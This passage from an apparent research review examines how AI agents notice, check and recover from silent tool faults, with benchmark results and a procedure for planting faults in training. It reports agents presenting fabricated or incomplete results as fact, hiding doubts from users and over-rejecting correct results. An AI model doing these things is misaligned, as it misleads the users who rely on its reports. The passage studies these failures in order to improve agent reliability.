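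Calling the same tool again can expose transient faults, such as those in Kraishan's tests. If the fault is permanent, like some of those in ToolMaze by Zhu and colleagues, the second call repeats the wrong result and falsely reassures the agent. When the two replies differ, the agent still has to work out which one to believe.

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages and scored how closely its answers matched the correct ones. It scored 44.8 with correct search results, 4.7 when every search returned unrelated text, and 9.5 when every search returned wrong but related text. When only the early evidence was misleading and later searches could return correct pages, it scored 39.1. This shows that much of the damage from a wrong result depends on whether the agent can still receive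 correct information. It doesn't prove that the agent was checking its results, because its ordinary next searches could have returned better pages anyway.

A second tool can expose a persistent fault if it draws on a different source. An invoice tool that reads the payment records would still show 80 when the order database is wrong. If both tools read the same faulty price list, their agreement doesn't show that the figure is correct. Some claims have no second source. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026), a study of how a model's predictions shift after a faulty reply, gives the example of a plausible note about a return policy that no other tool can confirm. The paper predicts that such a note would leave no trace in either of the two signals it examines, though its experiments did not include one.

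When a tool reports that a refund has gone through, the agent can read the payment records to see whether money has moved. This check exposes SSCBench's WriteEffect fault. The lookup has to come after the attempted change and before any other change to the same field. A missing refund contradicts the success message if the service guarantees that a reported refund is already on record, but not if new refunds can take a minute to appear.

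Finally, an agent can use background knowledge to reject results that no working shop would return, such as a negative price or a delivery date before the order date. Background knowledge helps less when the wrong value looks ordinary. In the Wikipedia experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.3 when its searches returned no evidence. That is well above its score with wrong evidence, so it would have done better to ignore the tool, but it's only half its score with correct results. A model has no memory of the price on one customer's order. SSCBench's definition of counterevidence also excludes remembered facts, because they don't reach the agent through the task's tools or messages.

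### When every source agrees on the wrong value

An operator can remove these ways of detecting the error one at a time. Suppose the customer returns the whole order and the operator drops the item that cost 15 from the reply. If it changes nothing else, the reply contains two items, a count of 3 and a total of 80, so the agent can work out that an item costing 15 is missing. If the operator also changes the count to 2 and the total to 65, the reply is consistent, but the invoice still shows 80. If the invoice tool also returns 65, everything the agent can look up fits an order of two items. The only reasonable refund is then 65, but an outcome reward scores it 0 because the correct refund is 80. The agent could still learn of the error from the customer, but only if the emulator's simulated customer knows what was in the order.

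If a language model writes every reply in an emulator, it is likely to spread a planted error to the tools that could have exposed it, even though no one intended this. The model usually has the earlier replies in its prompt, along with an instruction to stay consistent with them. That instruction is useful in ordinary training, but here it leads the model to repeat the error. When the agent calls the invoice tool, the model finds the planted total of 65 in the history and writes an invoice for 65. Storing the true order in code prevents this, as long as the operator changes only the tools that are supposed to share the fault.

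To test what happens without counterevidence, He and colleagues reran some of their cases with the authoritative source altered to agree with the planted fault. Adoption rose from 22 to 25 of 25 ItemOption pairs, and from 47 to 56 of 56 WriteEffect pairs. One would expect this complete adoption from the limit. The first increase is small because adoption was already high.

An agent can also miss available evidence because nothing prompts it to look. In another comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking back after a change. Runs with timely counterevidence fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and adoption rose from 76 to 115. The agent could still have detected these faults in principle, so unlike the previous group, they remain suitable for training.

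Real services also leave agents without evidence that a result is wrong. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the tools that cap their results and come from agent toolkits or Model Context Protocol servers, about two in five gave no sign that more records might exist. The researchers chose the software by hand, so the share may differ in other software. They also added a second customer to τ-bench's shop with the same name and zip code as an existing one. When the lookup returned the added customer first, even the two newest models they tried changed the wrong account in about one in five conversations.

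### How much evidence is left after a fault

In practice, removing evidence is a matter of degree. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests models on single tool calls. One of its perturbations, evidence loss, deletes parts of a tool's reply at light, medium or heavy severity. It can drop descriptive data, thin out the results, leave out an important field or cut off supporting details. The seven models tested got 14.2% of these cases right on average, the lowest score for any perturbation in the benchmark.

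Zheng and colleagues checked whether the cases were impossible or only hard. A human annotator looked at 60 of them, 20 at each severity, and judged whether the original answer could still be recovered from the tool's reply alone. The researchers also counted how many of the 144 cases at least one of the seven models had solved.

| Severity | Recoverable, in whole or part, by human judgment | Solved by at least one model |
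|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 (100%) | 23 of 48 (47.9%) |
| Medium | 14 of 20 (70%) | 25 of 48 (52.1%) |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 (35%) | 1 of 48 (2.1%) |
| All | 41 of 60 (68.3%) | 49 of 144 (34.0%) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the failures don't come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. This is convincing for the light cases, but at heavy severity the annotator found nothing recoverable in 13 of 20 cases. If an agent were trained on the heavy cases, an outcome reward would mostly penalize it for answers it had no way to get right.

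The two columns measure different things. The annotator's judgments include partial recovery, and it is easier to judge that an answer is recoverable than to recover it. The models also had the user's request, which the annotator was told to disregard, but they could not make further calls, so an agent with a second tool might solve some of the heavy cases.

A developer who keeps only the training tasks that models solve would throw away many useful ones. Models solved fewer than half of the light cases, although all of these looked recoverable in the human sample. The selection would also depend on which models the developer tries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone accounts for 21 of the 49 solved cases, and without it the share of cases solved falls from 34.0% to 19.4%.

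Recovering the answer is also a stricter standard than detecting the fault. An agent that gets an empty price field can detect that the price is missing even if it can't recover the value. It could still respond correctly by reporting that the price is missing.

### Deciding which faults to use in training

These results suggest a procedure for admitting a planted fault to training:

1. Confirm that the task is workable without the fault.
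2. Write the fault contract. Record the true value, the wrong value, how long the fault lasts, which source contradicts it and why the contradiction holds.
3. Check that the wrong value changes the correct outcome. If the customer returns only the item that cost 25, hiding the item that cost 15 makes no difference to the refund.
4. Build a second world in which the wrong value is true. Make every permitted lookup in both worlds and compare the replies. If they all match, reject the fault.
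5. Find a witness with the fault switched on, using only arguments that the agent could obtain. Confirm that the counterevidence arrives before the agent has to use the value.
6. Check again at the moment the fault fires, because the agent's earlier actions may have changed the order or closed off the source.

The fourth step applies Zhao and colleagues' limit. If the developer has covered every lookup and the simulated customer behaves the same in both worlds, matching replies prove that the fault is undetectable, which a failed search for a witness can't do. But a difference between the replies isn't enough to admit a fault, because it may be meaningless, such as a different record number. The fifth step must therefore show that the difference contradicts the wrong value.

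Most of this can run as code if the emulator stores its records. This is much harder when a language model invents the replies, because two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the fault. He and colleagues used human reviewers for their 120 cases, which would be too slow for a large training set. It is more practical for people to review each type of fault once and for code to check each instance. Each instance needs its own check because a fault that worked for one order may not work for another with different identifiers, permissions or relevant records.

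If a fault fails the procedure, the simplest choice is to discard it. Sometimes the developer can repair it instead, for instance by leaving the invoice correct or giving the simulated customer a receipt.

The other choice is to keep the fault and reward the agent for reporting uncertainty. An ordinary outcome reward doesn't do this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) changes the incentive by making wrong answers costly and treating abstention as an action in its own right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*λ*. An agent that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) from answering, so answering pays only if

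*p* > *λ* ÷ (1 + *λ*)

With *λ* = 4, the agent should answer when it is more than 80% sure, and with *λ* = 20, when more than about 95% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies the reward for "I don't know" and finds that moderate rewards can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

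These methods suit questions on which a model's confidence helps indicate whether it is right. When a tool fault is undetectable, the reply itself gives no such indication. If one in ten order records that look alike is wrong, the agent is 90% sure of each, and no value of *λ* lets it pick out the wrong one. It should trust them all at *λ* = 4 and report uncertainty about them all at *λ* = 20.

Rewarding uncertainty makes more sense when the agent can see a problem but can't solve it. *Bench2Robust* (2026), for example, includes training tasks in which every route to the goal is blocked and the right response is to escalate. A silent fault can leave the agent in a similar position, as when a customer wants a refund for an order whose prices add up to 107 but whose total is 80. If the shop has no invoice tool and the customer has forgotten what they paid, the agent can't tell which figure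 is wrong, but it can point out the mismatch and hold the refund until someone has checked.

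## How to measure whether an agent notices and checks

Task success doesn't measure whether an agent checks its tools' results. Suppose an agent is processing a refund and a tool returns a wrong value. If the agent notices a mismatch and holds the refund, it fails the task because the correct refund never went out. An agent that checks nothing still succeeds if the wrong value happens not to affect the refund.

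Even a clear rise in success under faults may have little to do with checking. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 118 data-analysis tasks in which the first suitable tool result was wrong and later ones were correct. The agent succeeded on 89%. Tao and Yin then ran it twice on each task and kept the second answer, without showing it the first answer or telling it to check anything. Success rose to 100%, because the fault had usually cleared by the second attempt. Explicitly telling the agent to check its first answer against the source data raised success only to 90%, although human graders who rescored a sample of 20 tasks found the two methods equal. Training on faults that clear by themselves could likewise teach an agent only to try again.

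### Eight measures

The measures below mostly follow the definitions of Tao and Yin and of Yang and colleagues. A run is exposed if the wrong result reached the agent.

| Measure | What counts | Share of which runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent treats the wrong result as a problem | Exposed runs |
| Cross-checking | The agent tests the result against another source, a repeated call or a known constraint before using it | Exposed runs |
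| Adoption | The wrong value ends up in the answer or action | Exposed runs |
| Override | The wrong value ends up in the answer or action | Exposed runs on questions the agent answers correctly without the tool |
| Recovery | The task ends correctly after the agent noticed or checked | Exposed runs |
| Warning | The agent tells the user about the problem | Exposed runs |
| False alarm | The agent treats a correct result as faulty | Fault-free runs |
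| Clean accuracy | The task ends correctly | Fault-free runs |

The last column matters because planted faults often don't reach the agent. In Tao and Yin's main tests, the agent received the wrong result in 74% to 86% of runs, depending on the software around the model. Counting the other runs would make every agent look more careful than it is.

An agent can notice a wrong tool result without mentioning it in the final answer, so a developer who reads only final answers may greatly undercount noticing. Tao and Yin look for noticing in the final answer, while Yang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong number from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Yet across all 14 models in the study, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong search result or number included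 a warning to the user.

Tao and Yin count an agent as cross-checking only if it makes a new tool call that produces relevant evidence. Saying that a result "may need verification" doesn't count. This rule is easy to apply, but it misses checks that need no tool call, such as adding up the prices in an order. It also doesn't show whether the agent had already used the value before checking it, so He and colleagues record when the counterevidence arrives.

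A check can also fail to help. Tao and Yin ran 1,572 trials in which the fault could recur, and in 101 of them the agent checked and still adopted a wrong answer. In 78 of these, every follow-up result was wrong too, so the agent looked for evidence and found none. In each of the other 23, at least one follow-up result was unaltered, though it didn't necessarily contain what the agent needed. Measuring only adoption would group all 101 with trials in which the agent never checked.

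Measuring clean accuracy, or accuracy when tool results are correct, helps detect agents that wrongly reject good results. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their own knowledge, mean adoption of wrong results fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%.

### Noticing loud and silent faults

Kraishan measured several of these behaviors separately in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, published in October 2026. The 24 tasks take place in simulated systems such as a file system, a trading interface and a travel booking service. Each model attempted every task twice in each of five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, and a silent corruption, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or an item missing from a list. The study tested two models from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen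 families: a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and an ordinary "instruct" model. An extra set of runs for the two Claude models brought the total to 1,920 trials.

A separate language model judged whether the agent had noticed. It was given one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but was not told whether there was a fault. On 92 trials that Kraishan also coded by hand, the model's labels matched Kraishan's 85.9% of the time. That is a κ of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kraishan also tried a finer scheme that separated agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away, but dropped it because its κ was only 0.47.

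Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with loud faults and 58.8% of trials with silent ones. The rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of one another, although the faults call for different responses. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the call had succeeded. The 58.8% therefore overstates how often agents noticed silent faults, because some of those reports would have appeared with or without a fault.

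Across loud and silent faults, the reasoning models noticed faults less often than their instruct counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, but were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen (16.6 points) and not statistically reliable for DeepSeek. An agent that notices a problem but doesn't mention it counts as having missed it, which could affect reasoning models more if they resolve the problem before writing anything. Three pairs are also too few for a general claim about reasoning models, but the result does show that changing course is different from noticing a fault.

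Recovery didn't differ reliably between the two types of model. Kraishan counts a run as recovered if the simulated system ends in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model, whether or not the agent noticed anything. By this measure, agents recovered from silent faults in 60.4% of trials. Even two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because the agents vary from run to run. Most of the unrecovered trials therefore can't be attributed to the fault. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

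The measure also misses much of the harm a silent fault can do. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the customer, nothing in the simulated system changes, so the run can still count as recovered.

In the pooled results, agents recovered about as often when they noticed the fault (55.6% of trials) as when they didn't (55.7%). These results mix fault types, and silent faults were both the hardest to notice and among the easiest to recover from. Within a fault type, agents recovered more often when they noticed the fault, but the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. A training run could therefore raise recovery without improving noticing, or the reverse.

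In the extra runs, Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 59.6% of silent faults with the instruction and 60.6% without it.

### Better detection or just more suspicion

An agent can catch more faults by getting better at recognizing them or by reporting problems more readily. Signal detection theory distinguishes the two. It assumes that each result gives the agent some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that the agent reports a problem when the evidence passes a threshold. Some correct results look odder than some wrong ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

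Let *H* be the hit rate (the share of faults the agent notices) and *F* the false-alarm rate. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first quantity, sensitivity, measures how far apart faulty and correct results appear to the agent. It is zero if the agent can't tell them apart. The second, the criterion, describes the threshold, and a lower value means a more suspicious agent. Kraishan's rates give

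- silent faults: *d*′ = *z*(0.588) − *z*(0.268) ≈ 0.22 + 0.62 = 0.84
- loud faults: *d*′ = *z*(0.913) − *z*(0.268) ≈ 1.36 + 0.62 = 1.98

These figures are rough. They pool six models, and the 95% intervals are 45.7% to 71.2% for the silent-fault rate and 17.8% to 36.5% for the fault-free rate. But we can still use them to work out what greater suspicion alone would do. The table starts from the silent-fault rates and changes either the threshold or the sensitivity.

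| Agent | Faults noticed | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 58.8% | 26.8% | 0.84 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Still more suspicious | 90% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Better at telling results apart | 80% | 26.8% | 1.46 |

The second and fourth rows show the same gain in faults noticed, from 58.8% to 80%. But the agent in the second row is no better at telling wrong results from correct ones, and it now doubts half of the correct ones. A developer who reported only the faults noticed would miss this.

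This happens in practice when language models check one another's work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. The evidence against each error was visible to the models. When they were also given a detailed account of how the recommendation had supposedly been verified, they rejected 60% of correct recommendations, up from 39%. They already caught 99% of the errors without the account, so there was almost no room for improvement. Sensitivity stayed roughly level (2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it), while the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59.

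Training can produce the same shift. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of copies of models to favor action, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. This changed how readily the models judged an action worthwhile (their criterion) but did not significantly change their ability to tell good actions from bad (their sensitivity). Training on correct answers instead raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion.

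Reinforcement learning may also change both how well a model detects errors and how readily it expresses doubt. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave a model partial solutions to mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. Over one reinforcement learning run, *d*′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09, but the model also wrote such words more often after correct steps. If only caught errors had been counted, the whole increase would have looked like better detection.

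More suspicion is sometimes worthwhile. In Chen and colleagues' example, with equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, the stricter threshold is better if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. A shop might accept that ratio for large refunds, but it should recognize that the stricter threshold makes the agent more cautious without improving its judgment.

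### Ignoring a correct result

An agent trained to doubt its tools may also reject results it should use. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for this with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, a simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model probably remembers, such as a different share price, and the model should use the tool's value. The other 250 need no tool.

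Soni labels a response "Result-Ignore" if the model calls the tool but doesn't use what it returns. Across 19 models, this happened in 0.67% to 30.43% of the tasks that needed a tool. Most models were below 6%, and the two Llama 3.1 models had the highest rates. Among the other 17 models, the median rate was highest for finance tasks, perhaps because the models have memorized old prices and market values.

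The setup is almost the same as in Yang and colleagues' override test, where a tool also contradicts something the model knows, but the correct behavior is the opposite. An agent that always trusts its memory would do well on override and badly on *ToolFailBench*, and an agent that always trusts the tool would do the reverse. To do well on both, an agent needs to judge when its memory is likely out of date or consult another source. *ToolFailBench* doesn't let the model consult another source after seeing the result, because it must answer after one round of tool use. The benchmark can show that an agent ignores correct results, but not whether the agent would have resolved its doubt by checking.

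If training on planted faults makes an agent call tools more often, the tasks that need no tool can help show whether the extra calls are checks or just a habit. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool in 77.7% of these tasks, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, never did.

### Tests that a training claim needs

To show that training taught an agent to check, a developer needs matched fault-free runs of the same tasks, before and after training. Several runs per task are better than one, because Kraishan's agents were often inconsistent from one run to the next. It also helps to train a second agent for just as long without planted faults, since any improvement the two agents share comes from extra practice rather than the faults.

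The test should include kinds of faults and tools absent from training. For example, a fault that persists when the call is repeated would expose an agent that had only learned to repeat every call. An agent trained on order records should also be tested on something like flight bookings, where it can't rely on having learned that totals are often wrong.

*AgentRobustBench* trained a small model on requests and tool descriptions altered with flaws such as typos and misleading tool names, then tested it on timeouts, server errors and other runtime faults that were absent from training. The model regained about 27% of the accuracy that a comparable model lost to these faults. The training did transfer to new faults, but most of these faults are obvious and the model gets credit for retrying correctly, so the test shows that the model persists, not that it doubts believable results.

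Faults also have to be rarer in the test than in training. Suppose half of 1,000 results are wrong. The "more suspicious" agent from the table notices 400 faults and raises 250 false alarms. If only 10 are wrong, it notices 8 and raises 495 false alarms, or about 62 for every fault it catches.

The agent's threshold may also depend on the fault rate. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, rather than 20%, made them more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while their ability to tell the texts apart stayed about the same. In the other 24, the models gave nearly the same answer to every text at either rate. Only a test with a low fault rate would show whether training with frequent faults has had a similar effect on an agent.

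The last test concerns who wrote the faults, because an agent may have learned to recognize the emulator's style instead of checking the content. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model planted 50 contradictions in scientific papers, and human raters found that 34% of them didn't fit coherently with the neighboring sentences. Signs that a model wrote the faults can also be subtler. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of the model-written programs for students' work, but as a group the model's errors were tidier and less varied than the students' errors, and nearly half were faulty conditions.

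One remedy is to test on faults that a different model wrote, and on real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) used both tests on detectors for false statements in scientific peer reviews. The detectors were trained on errors planted by one model and did almost as well on errors planted by two others. One detector also found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, so it had learned more than just the style of one model. But its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms if that rate applies to each of the other reviews.

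A developer can separate style from content more directly in tool results by varying each independently. Ordinary code changes a value but keeps the wording, and the emulator rewords some correct results without changing any facts.

| Tool result | Agent that checks the content | Agent that has learned the emulator's style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, original wording | No alarm | No alarm |
| Correct, reworded by the emulator | No alarm | False alarm |
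| Wrong, altered by code | Notices | Misses it |
| Wrong, written by the emulator | Notices | Notices |

A test that uses only the first and last rows can't distinguish these agents. Code that alters values can also leave traces, such as long decimals from multiplying prices, so the altered values need the same rounding as real ones. If an agent flags results only because the emulator reworded them, the developer can reword correct results during training too, so that the style no longer predicts a fault.

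## How agents treat wrong results without special training

In *Tools Fail*, an early test of silent faults, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's answer already in the prompt. The researchers had altered that answer by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign, so a correct 25 could become 21, 205 or −25. The models' accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with using no tool. They often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it.

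Most of the models did better when the researchers warned them, in two sentences, that the tool can give incorrect answers and asked them to verify its output. The table shows the share of problems each model answered correctly with the broken calculator, first when it answered directly and then when it reasoned step by step.

| Model | Direct, no warning | Direct, warning | Reasoning, no warning | Reasoning, warning |
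|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 53% | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 82% | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 16% | 14% | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 57% | 76% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

The models did better when judging the calculator was their only task. Sun and colleagues showed them 300 wrong and 300 correct calculator answers and asked them to accept or reject each one. Without a warning, GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It had answered only 23% of the problems correctly with the broken calculator. The larger models caught most errors even in problems they couldn't solve themselves. But with a warning or similar cues, GPT-3.5 and Command-R also rejected many correct answers.

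The study's second test used errors the tools made on their own rather than planted ones. In ALFRED, a simulated household where a robot follows instructions, one tool identifies the objects in the camera image and another plans the next movement. If the first tool labels a tomato as an apple, the planner receives the mistake without any error message. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to accept or reject each tool's output, and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

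The warning changed these scores by between −2 and +6 points. A checklist of ways the planner could fail helped Gemini more, raising its F1 score from 49 to 63 when it answered directly, but a checklist made little difference for the object detector. The test sets were small (490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs), but the results suggest that a general warning has less effect when a model has no simple way to work out the right answer.

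### How often newer models adopt a wrong value

In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 14 models that decide for themselves when to call a tool. The table gives the average results for the most plausible search errors, for summaries in which a false claim replaces a true one, and for the smaller of the two sizes of code error.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Range across models | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
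| Web search | 68.0% | 41.1% to 83.4% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent that summarizes documents | 40.1% | 22.5% to 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 4.9% to 60.4% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the more worrying figure because it covers only questions the agent answers correctly without the tool. Four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet they adopted the executor's wrong number in 49% to 60% of runs on problems they could solve. No model resisted wrong results from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B, for example, adopted 4.9% of the wrong numbers from the executor but 67.7% of the wrong search answers.

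Larger commercial models did somewhat better on search. On a subset of 90 questions, the adoption rate was 48.9% for Grok 4.6, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52.0% for GPT-5.4 and 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. Ninety questions are too few to rank the four models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since.

How often agents adopt a wrong result depends partly on its plausibility. In the search tests, they adopted 68.0% of answers that were once true or easy to confuse with the truth, 36.9% of invented names and absurd numbers, and 12.6% of answers borrowed from unrelated questions. A likely reason for the gap between the last two is that an invented name still fits a question about Germany's chancellor, whereas a borrowed answer such as "11" doesn't. In the arithmetic tests, agents adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers with the correct sign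 and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. Agents thus seem to catch errors that break an obvious expectation about the form of the answer and to miss most others.

The override rate was almost as high for facts that never change (53.9%) as for those that change fast (56.1%). Trusting a search over memory makes sense when the memory may be outdated. If a model remembers one chancellor and five web pages name another, the pages are usually right. But the agents also gave up correct answers that could not have become outdated. All 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results.

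A stronger objection is that the search agents couldn't have found evidence against the wrong answer. Every altered result supported it, including those from further searches. An agent could check the tool only against its memory, which doesn't count as counterevidence under SSCBench's definition. The 68.0% adoption rate therefore measures how often agents trust a tool that consistently contradicts what they may remember. They might adopt the wrong answer less often if some pages were correct.

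The same objection applies more strongly to a test in which agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents they could not read, relying on a sub-agent's report. When one decisive sentence in the report was false, the agents adopted the wrong answer 94.7% of the time. Accepting the report was sensible, because without it they got only 40.3% of these questions right.

Agents could get more evidence of a fault from the code executor. It multiplied every number a program printed by an error factor that stayed the same throughout a problem. Running the same program twice would therefore not have revealed the fault, but an agent that suspected the tool could have printed the number 1 and seen something like 1.1.

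The arithmetic results also depended on where the number came from. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers from the user instead of the executor, mean adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. Adoption of wrong search answers and summaries barely changed. The user's version also removed the tool and the instruction to use it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source. Still, it shows that these models can reject the wrong numbers, and that something about handing a calculation to a tool makes them less likely to.

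Errors also add up when a task needs several tools. Yang and colleagues tested six models on 54 tasks that each required a factual lookup and a calculation. The models solved over 98% of the tasks on average when the tools were correct. When both tools gave wrong results, they solved 26.2% if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% if a search did.

### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Agents can notice a wrong result and still give a wrong answer. In the arithmetic tests, the two Qwen models, whose full reasoning is available to read, often noted a conflict with the tool's result and even stated the correct value in their reasoning, but they rarely warned the user. Qwen3-30B-Think gave no warning in any of the 355 runs in which it adopted a mildly wrong number, and Qwen3-235B-Think gave one in 12 of 173 such runs.

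The pattern was weaker for web search, where the two models mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of the runs in which they adopted a wrong answer. It is also unclear how far the pattern extends to other models. GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% of its code runs, but OpenAI provides summaries of the reasoning, which may omit doubts. The definition of a conflict also included remarks about rounding or formatting, though this matters less for the many runs where the correct number appeared in the text.

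Muse-Glimmer-30B warned the user in 53.3% of the runs in which it adopted a wrong search answer. Across search and code, 4.2% of answers that adopted a wrong result included a warning. Excluding this model lowers that share to 1.5%.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the internal activity of three models differs between correct and wrong results. They recorded each model's activity just after the code executor's first reply and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the recorded values, to tell the two apart. If the probe works, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. The probes scored 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

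This doesn't prove that the models recognized the errors as errors. A probe can also pick up differences in form, such as extra decimal places or an unexpected minus sign, and a model may not use everything a probe can find. The researchers also took the average difference in internal activity between wrong and correct cases and added it to a model's activity as it wrote. This generally lowered adoption, so the difference affects behavior. A small addition also made Qwen3-30B more accurate when tool results were wrong, without making it less accurate when they were correct. Adoption fell in the other two models without a similar gain in accuracy, and the largest addition made all three less accurate even when the tool was right.

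### Recovering when another call would help

Unlike the search agents, agents in ToolMaze could sometimes get around a fault by taking another route. Zhu and colleagues gave the tasks four levels of complexity, from a single chain of tools to networks with several alternative routes. They ran each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault, which were either loud or silent and either transient or permanent. A run counts as recovered if the agent retries after a transient fault, switches to a working route after a permanent one, or stops and reports the problem when no route exists.

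The table shows the average recovery rates for nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The gap between loud and silent faults averages about 37 percentage points across transient and permanent faults. It is smaller for permanent faults, probably because agents handle even the loud ones poorly, so they have less room to do worse on silent ones.

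The results were much worse without the warning, with eight of the nine models recovering from only 5% to 12% of the silent transient faults, although repeating the call once would have returned the correct data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when nothing went wrong and under 6% when the fault was silent and transient. Recovery was this rare even though ToolMaze's silent faults are deliberately obvious. The test's prompt may have made agents less willing to question a tool result, because it told them never to replace one with their own knowledge.

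Larger models completed more tasks but were not much better at recovering from faults. Zhu and colleagues fitted a trend to six models whose weights are public. For each tenfold increase in size, the success rate without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points, while the recovery rate rose by 4.88. However, the models came from different developers and differ in much more than size, and the recovery rate combines loud and silent faults.

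Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They tested two models from one family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on faults in the proportions they had found in thousands of public bug reports. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. But only about 19% of the faults were silent, so the result is mostly about faults that produce visible errors.

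The adoption rates from Yang and colleagues are more informative about silent faults alone. The larger of two Qwen models adopted fewer wrong values with all three tools. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model adopted fewer wrong values than the 20-billion-parameter version for search and summaries, but slightly more for code. Reasoning mattered more than size in the Qwen family. Turning on thinking lowered Qwen3-235B's adoption rate from 75.7% to 57.7% for search and from 37.9% to 19.2% for code.

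### Incomplete data and confident answers

The most harmful silent fault in these studies may be one that contains no false value. Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, for 2,100 runs in total. They counted a run as an honest failure if the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or stated no result, and as a fabrication if it presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Overall, 45.6% of the runs ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in honest failure and 17.3% in fabrication.

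Fabrication was most common, at 38.3%, when a tool returned only part of the data. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because it had added up only the half of the rows it received. Its arithmetic was right, so "fabrication" is a harsh word for this mistake, but a user would still see a wrong number stated with confidence. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of the runs ended in honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication.

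The comparison between fault types could be misleading if incomplete data tended to occur in harder tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply was incomplete, 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and 16.0% when it stated that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, fabricated in 25% of runs with incomplete data and in none when told the data was unavailable. The content of the reply therefore strongly affects whether an agent invents an answer or admits failure.

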